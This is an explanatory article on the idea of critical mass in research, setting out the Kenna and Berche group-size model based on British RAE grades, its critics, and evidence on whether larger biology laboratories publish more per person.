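# Critical mass and minimum viable size of research groups and communities

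## What it means for a research group or community to be large enough

In research, people use "critical mass" to mean the smallest number of researchers who can do good work together or keep their field going. Ministers and university managers invoke it when they decide which departments to fund, and scientists invoke it when the last experts in a technique near retirement. It also comes up in young fields such as AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The term has no single agreed meaning. The number of researchers needed depends on the purpose, since a group can be big enough to write excellent papers but too small to train its successors.

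### From uranium to universities

Critical mass has an exact meaning in physics. *Critical mass*, a page in the US Department of Energy's online history of the Manhattan Project, defines it as the least fissionable material that can keep a chain reaction going. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while the rest escape or are absorbed by atoms that do not split. As Wellerstein explains in *Critical mass* (2015), the reaction sustains itself if each neutron leads, on average, to at least one more. It dies away if the average is below one and grows exponentially if it is above one.

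Mass matters because neutrons deep inside a large lump have further to travel before they escape, but the lump's shape and the material around it matter as much. A bare solid sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction. If a heavy material surrounds the sphere and reflects neutrons back, 10 to 15 kilograms is enough for a bomb. A hollow sphere can contain more than 50 kilograms without sustaining a chain reaction. For this reason, Wellerstein prefers the term "critical system" to "critical mass".

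The term "critical mass" implies both a threshold and a process that sustains itself beyond that threshold. The two go together in uranium, but they need not in research. The quality of research could improve once a group reaches a certain size without anything becoming self-sustaining, and a community could last a century at a size that has no particular effect on quality.

Reed's *A reader Inquires* (2004) traces the term in print to a May 1939 paper by the French physicist Francis Perrin, who put the "masse critique" of a uranium oxide at 40 tonnes. By the 1970s the term had spread well beyond physics. In a 1978 passage quoted at the start of Marwell and Oliver's *The critical mass and the problem of collective action* (1993), the economist Thomas Schelling saw the same principle in epidemics, fashion, jaywalking and the extinction of species. Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter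 built models of it, and Krauth's *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* sketches the history of these models. In them, each person makes a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to join a riot, and "yes" becomes more attractive as more people choose it. The metaphor fits these models well because the crowd can settle at a low or a high level of participation, and a few extra people can tip it from one to the other.

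The term "critical mass" fits some collective efforts less well than others. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) remarked that activists and scholars used the phrase loosely, and asked how much each further contribution achieves. Suppose residents telephone city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class district, the first call gives a 0.4 chance of a repair, the second raises it to 0.7 and the third to 0.8, so each call adds less than the one before (diminishing returns). In a poor district with little influence, twenty calls bring the chance only to 0.01 and forty to 0.1, but sixty bring it to 0.9. Returns there are increasing, so it makes sense to speak of a critical mass of calls needed before a repair becomes likely.

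In *Academic research groups*, Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) report that in British assessment data, average research quality rises with group size, then rises more slowly. They found no sudden jump in quality at a threshold, and so they object to "critical mass" as they say most people understand it. Their own model has two critical masses, an upper one where the rise in quality slows and a lower one at half that size.

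### Four questions about size

In 2003 the British government wanted to link research quality to critical mass. Wellings (2003), in *Beware the red herring in pursuit of excellence*, urged it to tease apart several ideas about scale first, since larger departments might do better academic work without, say, having better commercial prospects. For the health of a research group or community, four questions need separate answers:

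- Does the average quality of the work jump at some size, or stop rising there?
- Does output per person rise as a group grows?
- Does the community replace the people who leave it?
- Does it keep its skills?

*Funding research excellence* (2011), by Jonathan Adams and Simon Thomson, measured quality and output per person separately for British university units in eight subjects. Its measure of quality was the grades that expert panels gave in the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, a periodic review that the government used in dividing research money among universities. Grades tended to improve with size up to a certain point, then stopped improving. Its measure of output was papers per staff member. If every unit had the same amount of paperwork, large units would publish more per head because they could spread it over more people, but the study found no significant relation between size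 and output per head. University Alliance, which published and paid for the study, speaks for 23 universities that stood to lose if money went only to the largest units. That is a reason to check the result against other data, although the study's finding that the smallest units tend to get lower grades makes a deliberate bias in their favour unlikely.

Whether a community replaces its members is the question closest to critical mass in physics. People retire, change field or leave research, and a community lasts only if others take their place. The replacement number is the average number of successors who stay in the specialty per researcher over a career, and it corresponds to the number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If it is below one, the community shrinks unless outsiders join. Headcount alone does not determine this rate, so a community of ten researchers who each train two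 lasting successors grows, while one of a thousand who average half a successor each slowly dies out. University Alliance also reported that its members taught over a quarter of British doctoral students in some professional subjects, but this figure measures the capacity to train, not how many of the students stayed in research.

A community can lose knowledge even if it replaces everyone who leaves, because much of what researchers know is tacit. People learn it by working with someone who has it, and nobody has fully written it down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge spread among scientists trying to build a TEA laser, a kind of gas laser first made in Quebec. In Physics Today's *Q&A Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins recalled that everyone who worked from published articles alone built something that looked like a laser but would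 not lase. The lead between a capacitor and the top electrode was too long, because a builder with only a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, and so got a short lead without having to know that it mattered.

Physicists had similar trouble with sapphire crystals. A group at Moscow State University reported that its crystals kept ringing for a very long time, and the best Western experiments could not match the result until a group from Glasgow visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team came to Glasgow. One of the Russian techniques was to hang the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat. For skills like these, the number that matters is how many people have the skill and are passing it on to someone else. In models of cultural learning, average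 skill falls from one generation to the next when the number of learners is below a threshold.

### One group, four answers

In an example with invented numbers, sixty people worldwide date ancient pottery by a delicate magnetic method, and five of them share a university laboratory.

Suppose that the average quality of research in a field rises with group size until a group has about eight members, and that a group of five publishes as many papers per person as groups of fifteen do. The group of five is then too small in terms of quality, because a sixth member would make everyone's work a little better, but its size does not reduce its output per person.

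Suppose that a career lasts thirty years, so about two of the sixty researchers leave each year. One former student of the five laboratory members gets a lasting job in the specialty every six years, so over thirty years the five produce five successors, a replacement number of one. At their present rate, the other fifty-five produce only twenty-five. The specialty as a whole therefore has thirty successors for sixty researchers, a replacement number of one half. If departures and arrivals both fall in proportion to the headcount, about thirty-six people will remain after thirty years. Because the five already replace themselves, enlarging their laboratory would not by itself fix the shortage elsewhere.

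Finally, suppose that only two of the sixty can prepare the samples properly, and that both work in this laboratory. If the university closes it, the specialty loses a twelfth of its members, including everyone who can prepare the samples. Such a closure is a common shock, a single event that removes many researchers at once. Five retirements spread over ten years would do less damage, because each expert could teach a successor before leaving. Doubling the specialty to 120 members would not help if none of the newcomers learned to prepare samples.

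### Whom to count

The example involves two units, a laboratory and a worldwide specialty, but studies of research use several more. The smallest is the set of authors on one paper, who may never have met and may never work together again. A principal investigator's laboratory consists of a scientist who wins grants and the students, technicians and postdoctoral researchers who work under that scientist. A department holds many such laboratories, some with little in common beyond their location. A specialty, or research community, includes everyone who studies the same problems with shared methods and can judge the others' results, wherever they work.

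The meaning of "group" varies. In British assessments, it means all the staff whom a university submits in one subject. Berche and colleagues note that this differs from a department, because some members of a department may do no research and a submission may draw on several departments. It also differs from a German research group, which tends to form around one senior professor. The British count leaves out many of the people who do the laboratory work. University Alliance used a staff category that covers principal investigators rather than postdoctoral researchers, reasoning that principal investigators apply for the grants, recruit the others and answer to the funders. A "group" of ten on that count might have forty people working in it.

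A number found for one of these units does not apply to another, because size has different effects in each. Extra authors on a paper allow a finer division of labour within one project. A larger department gives its members more colleagues to talk to, but the benefit stops growing once there are more than anyone can keep up with. A larger specialty has more referees, more places where a student can go next, and more laboratories where a technique can survive. A lone mathematician at a small college may belong to a thriving specialty of three hundred people, and a department of forty physicists may include only one who works on glass. The number also varies by field. By the measure Berche and colleagues use, five pure mathematicians are a large group, but five experimental physicists are a small one.

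Specialties are the hardest of these units to count. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, argued that the "social circles" sociologists had found among scientists were unlikely to match the groups that shared a paradigm, roughly a common way of doing science, because most of the research methods were unsuited to finding such groups. For example, two scientists can cite each other for years even if neither can run the other's experiment.

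Once the unit is settled, we still have to decide whom to count. An active researcher is someone who currently produces work in the specialty, not someone who used to or who only reads it. Assessors often count staff in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full working time, or the same amount spread over several people, so ten academics who each spend a tenth of their week on a subject count as 1 FTE, the same as one colleague who works on nothing else. The ten can carry on if one of them leaves, but perhaps none of them has the time to supervise a student or master a difficult technique.

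### Concentrate the money or spread it

Funders care about group size because they must choose between a few large groups and many small ones. In 2003, Britain was drifting towards funding a few large groups. Supporters argued that world-class research needs critical mass, that Oxford, Cambridge and London had it, and that groups without it wasted public money on minor projects.

Harrison (2003), in *Does High-Quality Research Require "Critical Mass"?*, recognised the argument from the history of Soviet aircraft engineering in the 1930s and 1940s. Officials first spread funds over many rival designs because they could not tell which would succeed. As projects multiplied and costs rose, they lost patience, called for concentration and closed the projects they judged weaker. Their judgments were sometimes wrong, because some designers were better at lobbying than at organising research. The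 large organisations that survived behaved like monopolies, and officials eventually rediscovered the merits of competition. Harrison did not claim to know whether research has a critical mass. In his account, neither policy lasted because neither markets nor officials had a good test of what research was worth.

Later contributors used data. In *Critical masses for academic research groups*, Kenna and Berche (2011) concluded that policies that concentrate support in ever fewer, larger institutions are unjustified. According to Coventry University's *Changing research policy*, the Russell Group, an association of large research universities that argues for concentration, nevertheless cited their research in a 2012 report for its evidence of maximum and minimum group sizes.

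Part of the disagreement is over whether size makes groups better or good groups grow larger. If size makes groups better, funders can raise quality by enlarging them. Adams and Thomson, in their study for University Alliance, suggest instead that good small units win money and grow, while poor large ones lose it and shrink. In that case, funding groups for their size would deprive good small units of the money they need to grow. Berche and colleagues reply that if this were the main mechanism, the best groups would attract ever more of the best people and quality would keep rising with size, which it does not. A single year's grades and headcounts cannot show which explanation is right, because larger groups would do better on average under either one.

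A funder may also want to preserve a specialty, even at the expense of the average grade. Some specialties exist only in a handful of small groups, each below the size at which grades level off. If the funder closed them all and gave the money to large departments in more fashionable subjects, the national average might well go up, but the specialty would disappear. Anyone who thinks the specialty could matter again in twenty years needs to know who is training its next researchers and who can still do its experiments, and assessment grades don't measure either.

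## The Kenna and Berche model of critical mass by discipline

The statistical physicists Ralph Kenna of Coventry University and Bertrand Berche of Nancy estimated a critical mass for each of more than twenty academic subjects. They fitted a simple model of contact between colleagues to the grades from Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise (RAE). The model gives each subject an upper critical mass, N_c, the group size above which quality rises more slowly or stops rising, and a lower one, N_k, which is half of N_c. Kenna and Berche describe groups smaller than N_k as vulnerable to extinction. The grades are fair evidence that quality levels off with size in many subjects. The evidence for the extinction claim is much weaker, because N_k comes from a calculation about where to put new staff that doesn't use any record of which groups closed.

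### People and pairs

If a group's research strength, S, were the sum of its members' strengths, and the average member contributed a, then a group of N people would have a strength of aN. Kenna and Berche define quality, s, as strength per head, so large and small groups would both have a quality of a on average, apart from differences in talent, prestige and luck.

Kenna and Berche's *The extensive nature of group quality* (2010) adds a bonus for every pair of colleagues who exchange ideas. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If all the pairs are in contact and the average pair adds b, the group's strength is

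S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2.

Dividing by N gives the quality, s = a + b(N − 1)/2, a straight line with slope b/2. Quality rises with size because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. Doubling a group from four people to eight, for example, raises the number of pairs from six to twenty-eight.

In an invented subject, a lone researcher scores 13 and each pair adds 6. A group of four has six pairs, so its strength is 4 × 13 + 6 × 6 = 88, or 22 per head. For a group of N researchers, the strength per head is s = 10 + 3N.

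Nobody can keep up with an unlimited number of colleagues, so the line cannot keep rising. Under the model's assumptions, a group larger than N_c splits into clusters whose members still talk to one another. If the limit in the invented subject is twelve people, a department of twenty-four works like two groups of twelve. Each person still has eleven partners, so quality stays at 46.

The full model also includes a term for cooperation between clusters. It counts pairs of clusters just as the earlier term counts pairs of people, so quality can keep rising slowly beyond N_c. The model therefore predicts two straight lines that meet at N_c, with s = a₁ + b₁N below it and s = a₂ + b₂N above it. Other things being equal, b₂ is proportional to 1/N_c², so it should be close to zero in subjects where N_c is large.

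### Where an extra post does most good

Kenna and Berche use the lower critical mass to decide which group should get the post when a funder can pay for one more researcher. They compare how much adding the researcher to each group would increase the subject's total strength.

In the invented subject, a new post adds 46 to the strength of a group that already has twelve or more members. A smaller group of N members has a strength of 10N + 3N², so one more person adds roughly 10 + 6N. A fifth member raises a group's strength from 88 to 125, a gain of 37. A tenth member raises it from 333 to 400, a gain of 67, because the newcomer brings nine new links as well as their own work. The rough gain equals 46 when N is 6, so a new post adds more strength to a group of between six and twelve members than to a large group, but less to a group of fewer than six.

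If quality is flat above N_c, the lower critical mass is half of N_c for any values of a₁ and b₁. Below N_c, strength grows at a rate of a₁ + 2b₁N. Above N_c, each added post raises strength by a₁ + b₁N_c. The two rates are equal when N = N_c/2. The same result holds for any quality curve that rises in a straight line and then goes flat, whatever causes the rise. The factor of one half therefore follows from algebra and does not depend on whether any group has ever closed.

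The quality of the work doesn't change abruptly at N_k either. In the example, quality is 25 in a group of five, 28 in a group of six and 31 in a group of seven. Berche and colleagues accept this, and call the lower critical mass "not directly perceptible or measurable".

In this model, closing a small group can raise total strength as much as moving staff into it. Take a group of four and a group of thirty in the invented subject. Moving one person from the large group to the small one lowers their combined strength by 9. Moving eight people raises it by 96, because both groups then have at least twelve members. Closing the small group and sending its four members to the large one also raises it by 96. Kenna and Berche reach the same result in general terms and say that merging is the shortest route to the best total. They then advise the small group to grow instead, to avoid extinction.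 Avoiding extinction is a reasonable aim, but the model gives no reason to prefer growth to closure.

The rule is also less exact where quality keeps rising beyond N_c, because the value of adding a post to a large group then increases with the group's size. In applied mathematics, the fitted lines are about s = 5 + 2.5N for small groups and s = 32 + 0.4N for large ones. On these figures, a post in a group of thirty adds about 56 to total quality (sN). A small group needs about ten members before a post there adds as much, compared with the published N_k of 6.2.

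### What the 2008 grades showed

The RAE divided British research into 67 subjects. Universities chose which staff to submit in each, and each full-time researcher normally put forward four publications or other outputs. Expert panels judged what share of a group's research was world-leading (4*), internationally excellent (3*), recognised internationally (2*), recognised nationally (1*) or below that. Kenna and Berche explain in *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* (2011) that outputs counted for 70 per cent of the assessment in mathematics, the research environment (income, infrastructure, research students) for 20 per cent and signs of esteem such as prizes for 10 per cent. In biology the split was 75, 20 and 5.

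Kenna and Berche turned the grades into a single score using the English funding council's 2009 formula for distributing money. The formula gave 4* work a weight of seven, 3* work three, 2* work one, and anything lower zero. The score is the percentage of work at 4*, plus three-sevenths of the percentage at 3*, plus one-seventh of the percentage at 2*. A group with 20 per cent of its work at 4*, 40 per cent at 3* and 30 per cent at 2* scores about 41 out of 100. When the council raised the weight of 4* work from seven to nine the following year, the estimates hardly changed, with N_k for physics going from 12.7 to 12.6.

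Kenna and Berche's *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (2010) reports the main results. Applied mathematics is the clearest case. Its 45 groups ranged from one person to just over 80, and the fitted N_c was 12.5, with 16 groups below it and 29 above. The table gives N_k for a selection of subjects. The last column shows the percentage of the variation in scores that the fitted lines explain.

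| Subject | N_k | Groups | Variation explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | at most 2 | 37 | 29 |
| Applied mathematics | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 45 | 74 |
| Statistics and operational research | 9 ± 3 | 29 | 60 |
| Philosophy and theology | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 80 | 50 |
| Biology | 10.4 ± 1.6 | 51 | 54 |
| Physics | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 42 | 53 |
| Chemistry | 18.1 ± 6.4 | 31 | 62 |
| Medical sciences | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 82 | 28 |
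| Computer science (three rival values) | 5.6 ± 2.4, 16.3 ± 4.3 or 24.6 ± 5.0 | 81 | 41 to 45 |

The order is plausible, since experimental subjects tend to have larger values than theoretical ones, and pure mathematics, where researchers mostly publish alone or in pairs, has the lowest. The prediction about slopes also holds fairly well. In sixteen subjects, all with an N_c above 14, quality levels off almost completely. In eight others it keeps rising, and six of those have a small N_c, as the model predicts. The exceptions are chemistry and business studies, which have a large N_c.

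Kenna and Berche also looked at France, whose national agency had assessed 41 institutions in 2008, only ten of them traditional universities. They converted its grades (A+, A, B and C) to the British scale, merged the British subjects into broad fields to match, and plotted both countries together. The two sets of points overlap well. But the French agency gave a single grade to large groupings that could contain several teams, so the data were too coarse to measure a breakpoint. The French data therefore support the general rise of quality with size but do not test N_c or N_k.

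### How well two lines fit

Some of the numbers in the table come from weak fits. In medical sciences, size explains little more than a quarter of the variation in scores, and in nursing and in art and design it explains about a fifth. Two medical groups of the same size can easily receive very different grades, so N_k is of little use for judging either one.

The chemistry data do not clearly show a bend. The smallest of the 31 groups had ten members, and one straight line explains 60 per cent of the variation, compared with 62 per cent for two lines. Kenna and Berche suggest that most small chemistry groups had already disappeared. This is possible, but a single year's data cannot distinguish groups that disappeared from groups that never existed or that a university chose not to submit.

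Pure mathematics has no detectable breakpoint either. Its scores rise gently along a single line, much like those of large applied mathematics groups. Kenna and Berche infer that every pure mathematics group is already above N_c, which must then be no more than four, the size of the smallest group. This inference assumes that a breakpoint exists. The same plot is also consistent with pure mathematics having no critical mass of either kind.

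Computer science has three candidate breakpoints, at about 11, 33 and 49 people, which fit almost equally well. The proposed explanation is that the subject combines several kinds of work, from formal theory to large empirical projects, each with its own critical mass. That may be right, but the grades don't show which computer scientists do which kind of work. Since N_k could be 6, 16 or 25, a manager with a group of fifteen can't tell whether it is above critical mass.

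The estimate for statistics came later because the first fit looked wrong. In Kenna and Berche's *Statistics of statisticians* (2011), quality appeared to rise with group size up to about 24 members and then fall. The largest of the 30 submissions was a joint one from Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities, with 30 people. Kenna and Berche removed it, arguing that the two universities did not form one cohesive group, and found a breakpoint at 17.4 ± 5.6 members. Even then, the difference between the slopes on either side of the breakpoint was not statistically significant.

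The same paper compares the two-line model with smooth curves. In applied mathematics, two lines explain 74 per cent of the variation and a logarithmic curve explains 73 per cent. In statistics, two lines explain 60 per cent and a cubic curve explains 61 per cent. Kenna and Berche prefer the lines because they follow from a theory of how colleagues interact, and say they know of no way to extract a critical mass from the other curves. This matters more than they acknowledge, because if quality rises steeply at first and then more and more gently, small groups still gain more than large ones from an extra member, but there is no particular size at which the gain changes abruptly, and therefore no breakpoint to halve to calculate the critical mass.

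Engineering is missing from the list of critical masses because Kenna and Berche found no clear pattern there, as they acknowledge. Still, leaving out the subjects where the method found no critical mass makes the model look more general than it is. An earlier review for the English funding council also sorted subjects by the link between volume and excellence. According to University Alliance's *Selectivity not concentration has driven excellence* (2009), experts at the University of Leeds found higher impact at high volume in engineering, and no clear pattern in mathematics, the arts and the humanities. Kenna and Berche found almost the opposite, with some of their tightest fits in applied mathematics and English literature. The two need not agree, since the Leeds categories concern impact and the RAE panels judged quality, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat either result as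 a fixed property of a subject.

### Good groups also grow

The dispute over whether quality drives size or size drives quality is sharper than most in this literature. University Alliance stated that its analysis of the 2008 grades showed "conclusively" that quality drives scale and not the reverse. *Concentration versus dispersion of research resources* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) used grades from the same exercise and concluded that size is the dominant influence on quality, ahead of individual calibre or the prestige of the university. Both claims are too strong because the data record each group only once.

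Kenna and Berche reply that if groups grew because they were successful, quality would have kept rising towards the maximum score of 100, but the best groups reached only about half of that. They treat good groups' ability to attract money and people as a secondary effect.

The reply works only if nothing else can stop the rise, but many things in a university can. A successful group may grow until it has hired most of the outstanding people it can attract. After that, its size may depend mainly on how many undergraduates need teaching. Quality would then rise with size among small groups and level off among large ones even if colleagues never spoke to each other, so a bend in the curve fits this explanation as well as it fits Kenna and Berche's.

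The model also assumes that the average strength of individuals does not depend on the size of their group, but Berche and colleagues give a good reason to think that it does. A large group gives a newcomer as many colleagues as they can keep up with, while a medium-sized group gives them fewer, so able researchers do better to join large groups. If they do, part of the slope that the model attributes to conversation comes from recruitment. The same problem affects Kenna's statement, which Jump (2010) reported in *Truth in numbers*, that collaboration has an effect ten times stronger than individual ability. The data contain only headcounts and grades, with no measure of individual ability or of who talked to whom.

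The grades may also favour size. Rogers, in *Environment and impact assessments need reform to remove disadvantages for smaller institutions*, points out that the criteria for research environment reward groups that win more grants and award more doctorates. For the 2014 exercise, Pinar and Unlu (2020), in *Determinants of quality of research environment*, found that in some subjects, Russell Group universities with a member on the panel scored higher than their measured environment could explain. Such bias could account for part of the slope in 2008 but hardly all of it, because environment was worth at most 20 points out of 100, and in applied mathematics the fitted score rises by about 29 points between a single researcher and the breakpoint.

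Shaun Hendy, a New Zealand researcher who had studied networks of inventors, suspected that the bend in the curve came from the way research was graded. Hendy argued in the NZ Herald that when a grading scale has a fixed maximum, two researchers may both get full marks even if one is far better. The scores of the strongest groups then bunch together, and the curve appears to flatten. Hendy saw no such flattening in patent data, where networks of tens of thousands of inventors were more productive than networks of thousands.

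Hendy's objection has some merit, because a revolutionary paper earned no more in the RAE than any other 4* paper. But it seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because large physics groups averaged about 40 out of 100, so most of their work fell short of the top grade and could have scored higher. The patent networks are also a different kind of unit, since Kenna and Berche's limit concerns close colleagues, and an inventor in a network of ten thousand may work closely with only five people.

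The best test would follow groups that grew for reasons unconnected with their quality and see whether they improved. Coventry University comes close to providing one. *Two cultures* (Kenna, 2020) reports that its seven applied mathematicians scored below average in 2008, and that the university then hired more on the basis of the model. By 2014 more than fifteen people were contributing to mathematical research there, but managers submitted only nine of them, in order to rank higher. Of the submitted papers, 87 per cent received one of the top two grades, which placed Coventry 12th of 53 on that measure. This evidence is limited because it comes from one university, which chose both whom to hire and whom to submit.

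### Departments are not teams

Kenna and Berche interpret N_c as the number of colleagues with whom a researcher can work meaningfully. They liken it to Dunbar's number, the limit of about 150 stable relationships that Robin Dunbar inferred from the brain sizes of primates. A limit set by human brains should be much the same for everyone, yet N_c ranges from 4 or fewer in pure mathematics to 48 in business and management. When a journalist raised this, Kenna dismissed the idea that pure mathematicians can communicate with no more than four people and said that physicists often need many people for an experiment, as Jump reported in *Do too many researchers spoil the outcome?* (2012). That explanation is sensible, but it makes N_c the number of colleagues the work requires, which depends on equipment and on customs of collaboration that can change.

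The unit of measurement makes the interpretation harder still. A "group" here is everyone a university submitted in one subject. Cambridge submitted 141.25 physicists, who certainly did not form a single team, and even a department of 25 may combine astronomers with people who study semiconductors. The model needs every pair in a small or medium group to be in contact. Kenna and Berche assume that submissions are coherent enough for this, but they applied a stricter standard to Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt, whose joint entry they dropped from the statistics data for its lack of cohesion. (They report that dropping the same two universities' joint entry in applied mathematics made little difference.)

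Lancaster, with 26 physicists, had the highest score in physics. Several other top groups were also just above N_c, with scores close to where they would be if the steep part of the line had continued. Kenna and Berche speculate that such groups are unusually cohesive, and on this basis recommend offices close together and warn against hot-desking and distance working. Chance is another possible explanation. Averages over 26 people vary more than averages over 140, so the highest scores will tend to come from the smaller groups on the plateau, even if they are no more cohesive than the larger ones.

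Individual groups also score far from the line in the other direction. In statistics, St Andrews had seven people, fewer than the N_k of nine, and scored 36.4, almost exactly the average for the subject. The 30 people from Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt scored 31.4. Berche and colleagues stress that their theory describes averages and should not be used to decide the fate of any one department.

### Did small groups disappear?

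If groups below N_k are unviable, a smaller share of them should survive from one assessment to the next than of groups above it. The original papers could not test this because they used grades from a single year. Their closest evidence comes from a study of co-authorship in condensed matter physics by Palla and colleagues, who found that teams with more than about 20 members differed in endurance from smaller ones. Kenna and Berche call this consistent with their N_c of about 25 for physics. Even on their reading, this evidence supports the upper critical mass, N_c, rather than N_k, which is about half as large for physics.

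Britain replaced the RAE with the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which reported in 2014 and again after an assessment in 2021. Kenna plotted the 2014 results for 53 mathematics groups and again found that quality rises with size and then levels off. The plot uses a different measure of quality, the percentage of papers in the top two grades, and a smooth S-shaped curve instead of two lines, so it supports the general shape but gives no new value for N_c and does not test N_k. The REF had also merged pure mathematics, applied mathematics and statistics into one subject, although their estimated critical masses differ severalfold. Berche and colleagues said they kept using the 2008 data because of such mergers.

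In sport science, BASES (2022), the British sport scientists' association, counted 13 universities that entered the subject for the first time in the 2021 assessment, three that returned after missing 2014 and four that left after 2014. The average submission grew from 15.5 to 23.8 FTE between the two assessments. Small groups do not seem to have closed in large numbers, but the count does not give the sizes of the four that left. Those four may not have closed either, since a university can move its staff to another subject or decide that entering is not worth the trouble.

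Changes in who was counted complicate any attempt to follow groups by size from 2008 to 2021. From 2014, groups had to submit case studies of their influence outside universities, with more required from larger groups. Kerridge, in *Peaks in submission sizes suggest rule changes did not stop institutional gaming*, found that in 2014 sizes just below a threshold for an extra case study were ten times as common as sizes up to one FTE above it. In 2021 universities had to submit all eligible staff, but sizes still bunched below the thresholds. A department whose recorded size fell from 21 to 19.8 FTE may therefore not have lost any staff. REF 2021 (2022) urged caution in comparing the 2014 and 2021 results.

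### From the model to policy

Kenna and Berche advise funders to give priority to medium-sized groups, between N_k and N_c, because an extra researcher there adds the most new links. If size does not cause quality, or causes only part of the slope, the benefit is smaller than the model predicts. The advice also depends on the exact value of the breakpoint, N_c. In statistics, only five of the 29 groups were above an N_c of 18, and Kenna and Berche concluded that most of the others had too few staff and that the subject needed investment. If N_c were just under 12, the low end of its margin of error, twelve groups would be above it.

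Kenna and Berche also used the model to explain a finding that was awkward for supporters of concentrated funding. Russell Group universities have larger research groups than those in the 1994 Group, an association of smaller research universities, but a citation study had found little difference between the two. They argued that most groups in both associations were already above N_c, the size beyond which growth adds volume but hardly any quality. Wendy Piatt, then director of the Russell Group, told Jump that critical mass was also about excellence across a whole institution, which headcounts within one subject do not measure. Les Ebdon of Million+, which represented newer universities, said that critical mass and concentrated funding were neither necessary nor sufficient for world-leading research.

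Several public bodies took up the work. According to Coventry University, the president of the physics section of France's national council of universities said that it had begun to consider group size when assessing academics. Coventry's later account, REF 2021's *Counting what Counts Confidently (CCC)*, lists reports for the British government and the OECD that cite the model, and an evaluation of the University of Jyväskylä in Finland that named group size among five factors of great importance for research quality. Coventry wrote both accounts to earn credit in the REF, which rewards such influence, so it had a strong incentive to present the evidence favourably. The work may also have influenced Research England, which in 2018 set aside £75 million for "pockets of excellence", a phrase that appears in at least three of the papers, but Kenna grants that this influence is hard to prove.

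None of these uses requires N_k to be a minimum size for survival, and it would be a mistake to treat it as one, whether for a physics department or an AI alignment agenda. For example, a university would be wrong to close a department of five applied mathematicians because N_k is 6.2, since N_k is a guide to placing new posts and doesn't predict whether a department will fail.

The confusion over units also appears in work that cites the model. In 2018 the Norwegian research institute NIFU found no effect of size across 210 university departments and institutions. According to REF 2021, NIFU held that this need not apply to research groups, and cited Kenna and Berche as clear evidence that those do have a critical mass. But Kenna and Berche had measured whole university submissions, which are much more like NIFU's departments than like research groups.

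## Whether larger groups produce more per person

A department head with money for one post can hire a scientist to start a new laboratory, or another assistant for a scientist who already has ten. Which choice produces more research depends on returns to size, meaning how output changes as a group grows. The British grades don't show this, because they measure quality, not output.

Studies of returns to size often fit the equation

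y = ax^b,

where y is the group's output, x is the number of members and a is a constant. If b is 1, doubling the group doubles its output, and output per person stays the same. If b is 0.5, the group must quadruple to double its output, so returns are diminishing and each member of the larger group accounts for half as much. If b is above 1, returns are increasing. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log y = log a + b log x, whose slope is b.

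### Papers from biology laboratories

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, estimated b for laboratories in British biology departments. They emailed 2,849 principal investigators to ask how many people worked in their groups. They kept the 398 who replied and had been at the same university for five years, then looked up the papers each had published in that time. Groups ranged from 1 to 31 members. The average was 7.3 including the investigator, typically with three doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers (postdocs). Groups published an average of 22 papers over the five years, with a range of 0 to 177.

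For papers, b was 0.57 (standard error 0.06), so a group twice as large published about 48 per cent more papers, or 26 per cent fewer per person. Size explained less than a fifth of the variation. Many small groups therefore published more than groups twice their size.

A raw count of papers can mislead in biology, where the average paper in the sample had 9.3 authors, many of them from other laboratories. Cook and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using only papers on which the investigator was first or last author, the usual positions for the scientist who led the project. About half the papers qualified, and b barely changed, at 0.56.

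Papers from larger groups were only slightly better, which was not enough to offset the smaller number of papers per person. The exponent was 0.12 for citations per paper and 0.10 for journal impact factor, which measures how often a journal's papers are cited. Group size explained about 2 per cent of the variation in each. Both measures are averages per paper, so any exponent above zero favours larger groups. Cook and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe these results, too, as diminishing returns because the exponents are below 1. Adding the exponents for papers and for citations per paper gives roughly 0.7 for a group's total citations, so citations per person also fall as groups grow, though less steeply than papers per person.

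### One investigator, many assistants

Large laboratories might publish less per head because they are badly coordinated. They might also do so simply because each has only one principal investigator, who contributes more than anyone else. To separate these explanations, Cook and colleagues fitted a straight line to the numbers of papers themselves instead of their logarithms:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9m,

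where m is the number of members besides the investigator. Letting the line bend did not significantly improve the fit, so there was no sign that the twentieth member added less than the third. On this evidence, large groups do not become inefficient. Their output per person falls because the investigator's ten papers make up a smaller share of the total.

The table applies this line to twenty people divided in different ways.

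| Arrangement | Investigators | Papers in five years | Papers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 20 | 1 | 46 | 2.3 |
| Two groups of 10 | 2 | 54 | 2.7 |
| Four groups of 5 | 4 | 71 | 3.5 |
| Ten groups of 2 | 10 | 120 | 6.0 |

The small groups do better only because they contain more investigators. Replacing an ordinary member with an investigator adds 8.2 papers over five years, but investigators cost more. An investigator adds about ten papers and an ordinary member about two, so an ordinary member is better value only if they cost less than about 19 per cent as much as an investigator. Cook and colleagues reached nearly the same figure by replacing headcount with cost in the original equation. If ordinary members cost 20 per cent as much as an investigator, b rises to 1.0, and if they cost 10 per cent as much, it rises to 1.5.

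If an assistant costs half as much as an investigator, an investigator with eighteen assistants costs as much as ten investigators and publishes about 44 papers. The same money would pay for five investigators with two assistants each, who would publish about 70. If an assistant costs only a tenth as much as an investigator, the large group would publish more than small groups with the same total budget, which would publish about 32 papers. Cook and colleagues think it unlikely that a British investigator costs more than five times as much as the average postdoc or doctoral student, so they favour hiring more investigators.

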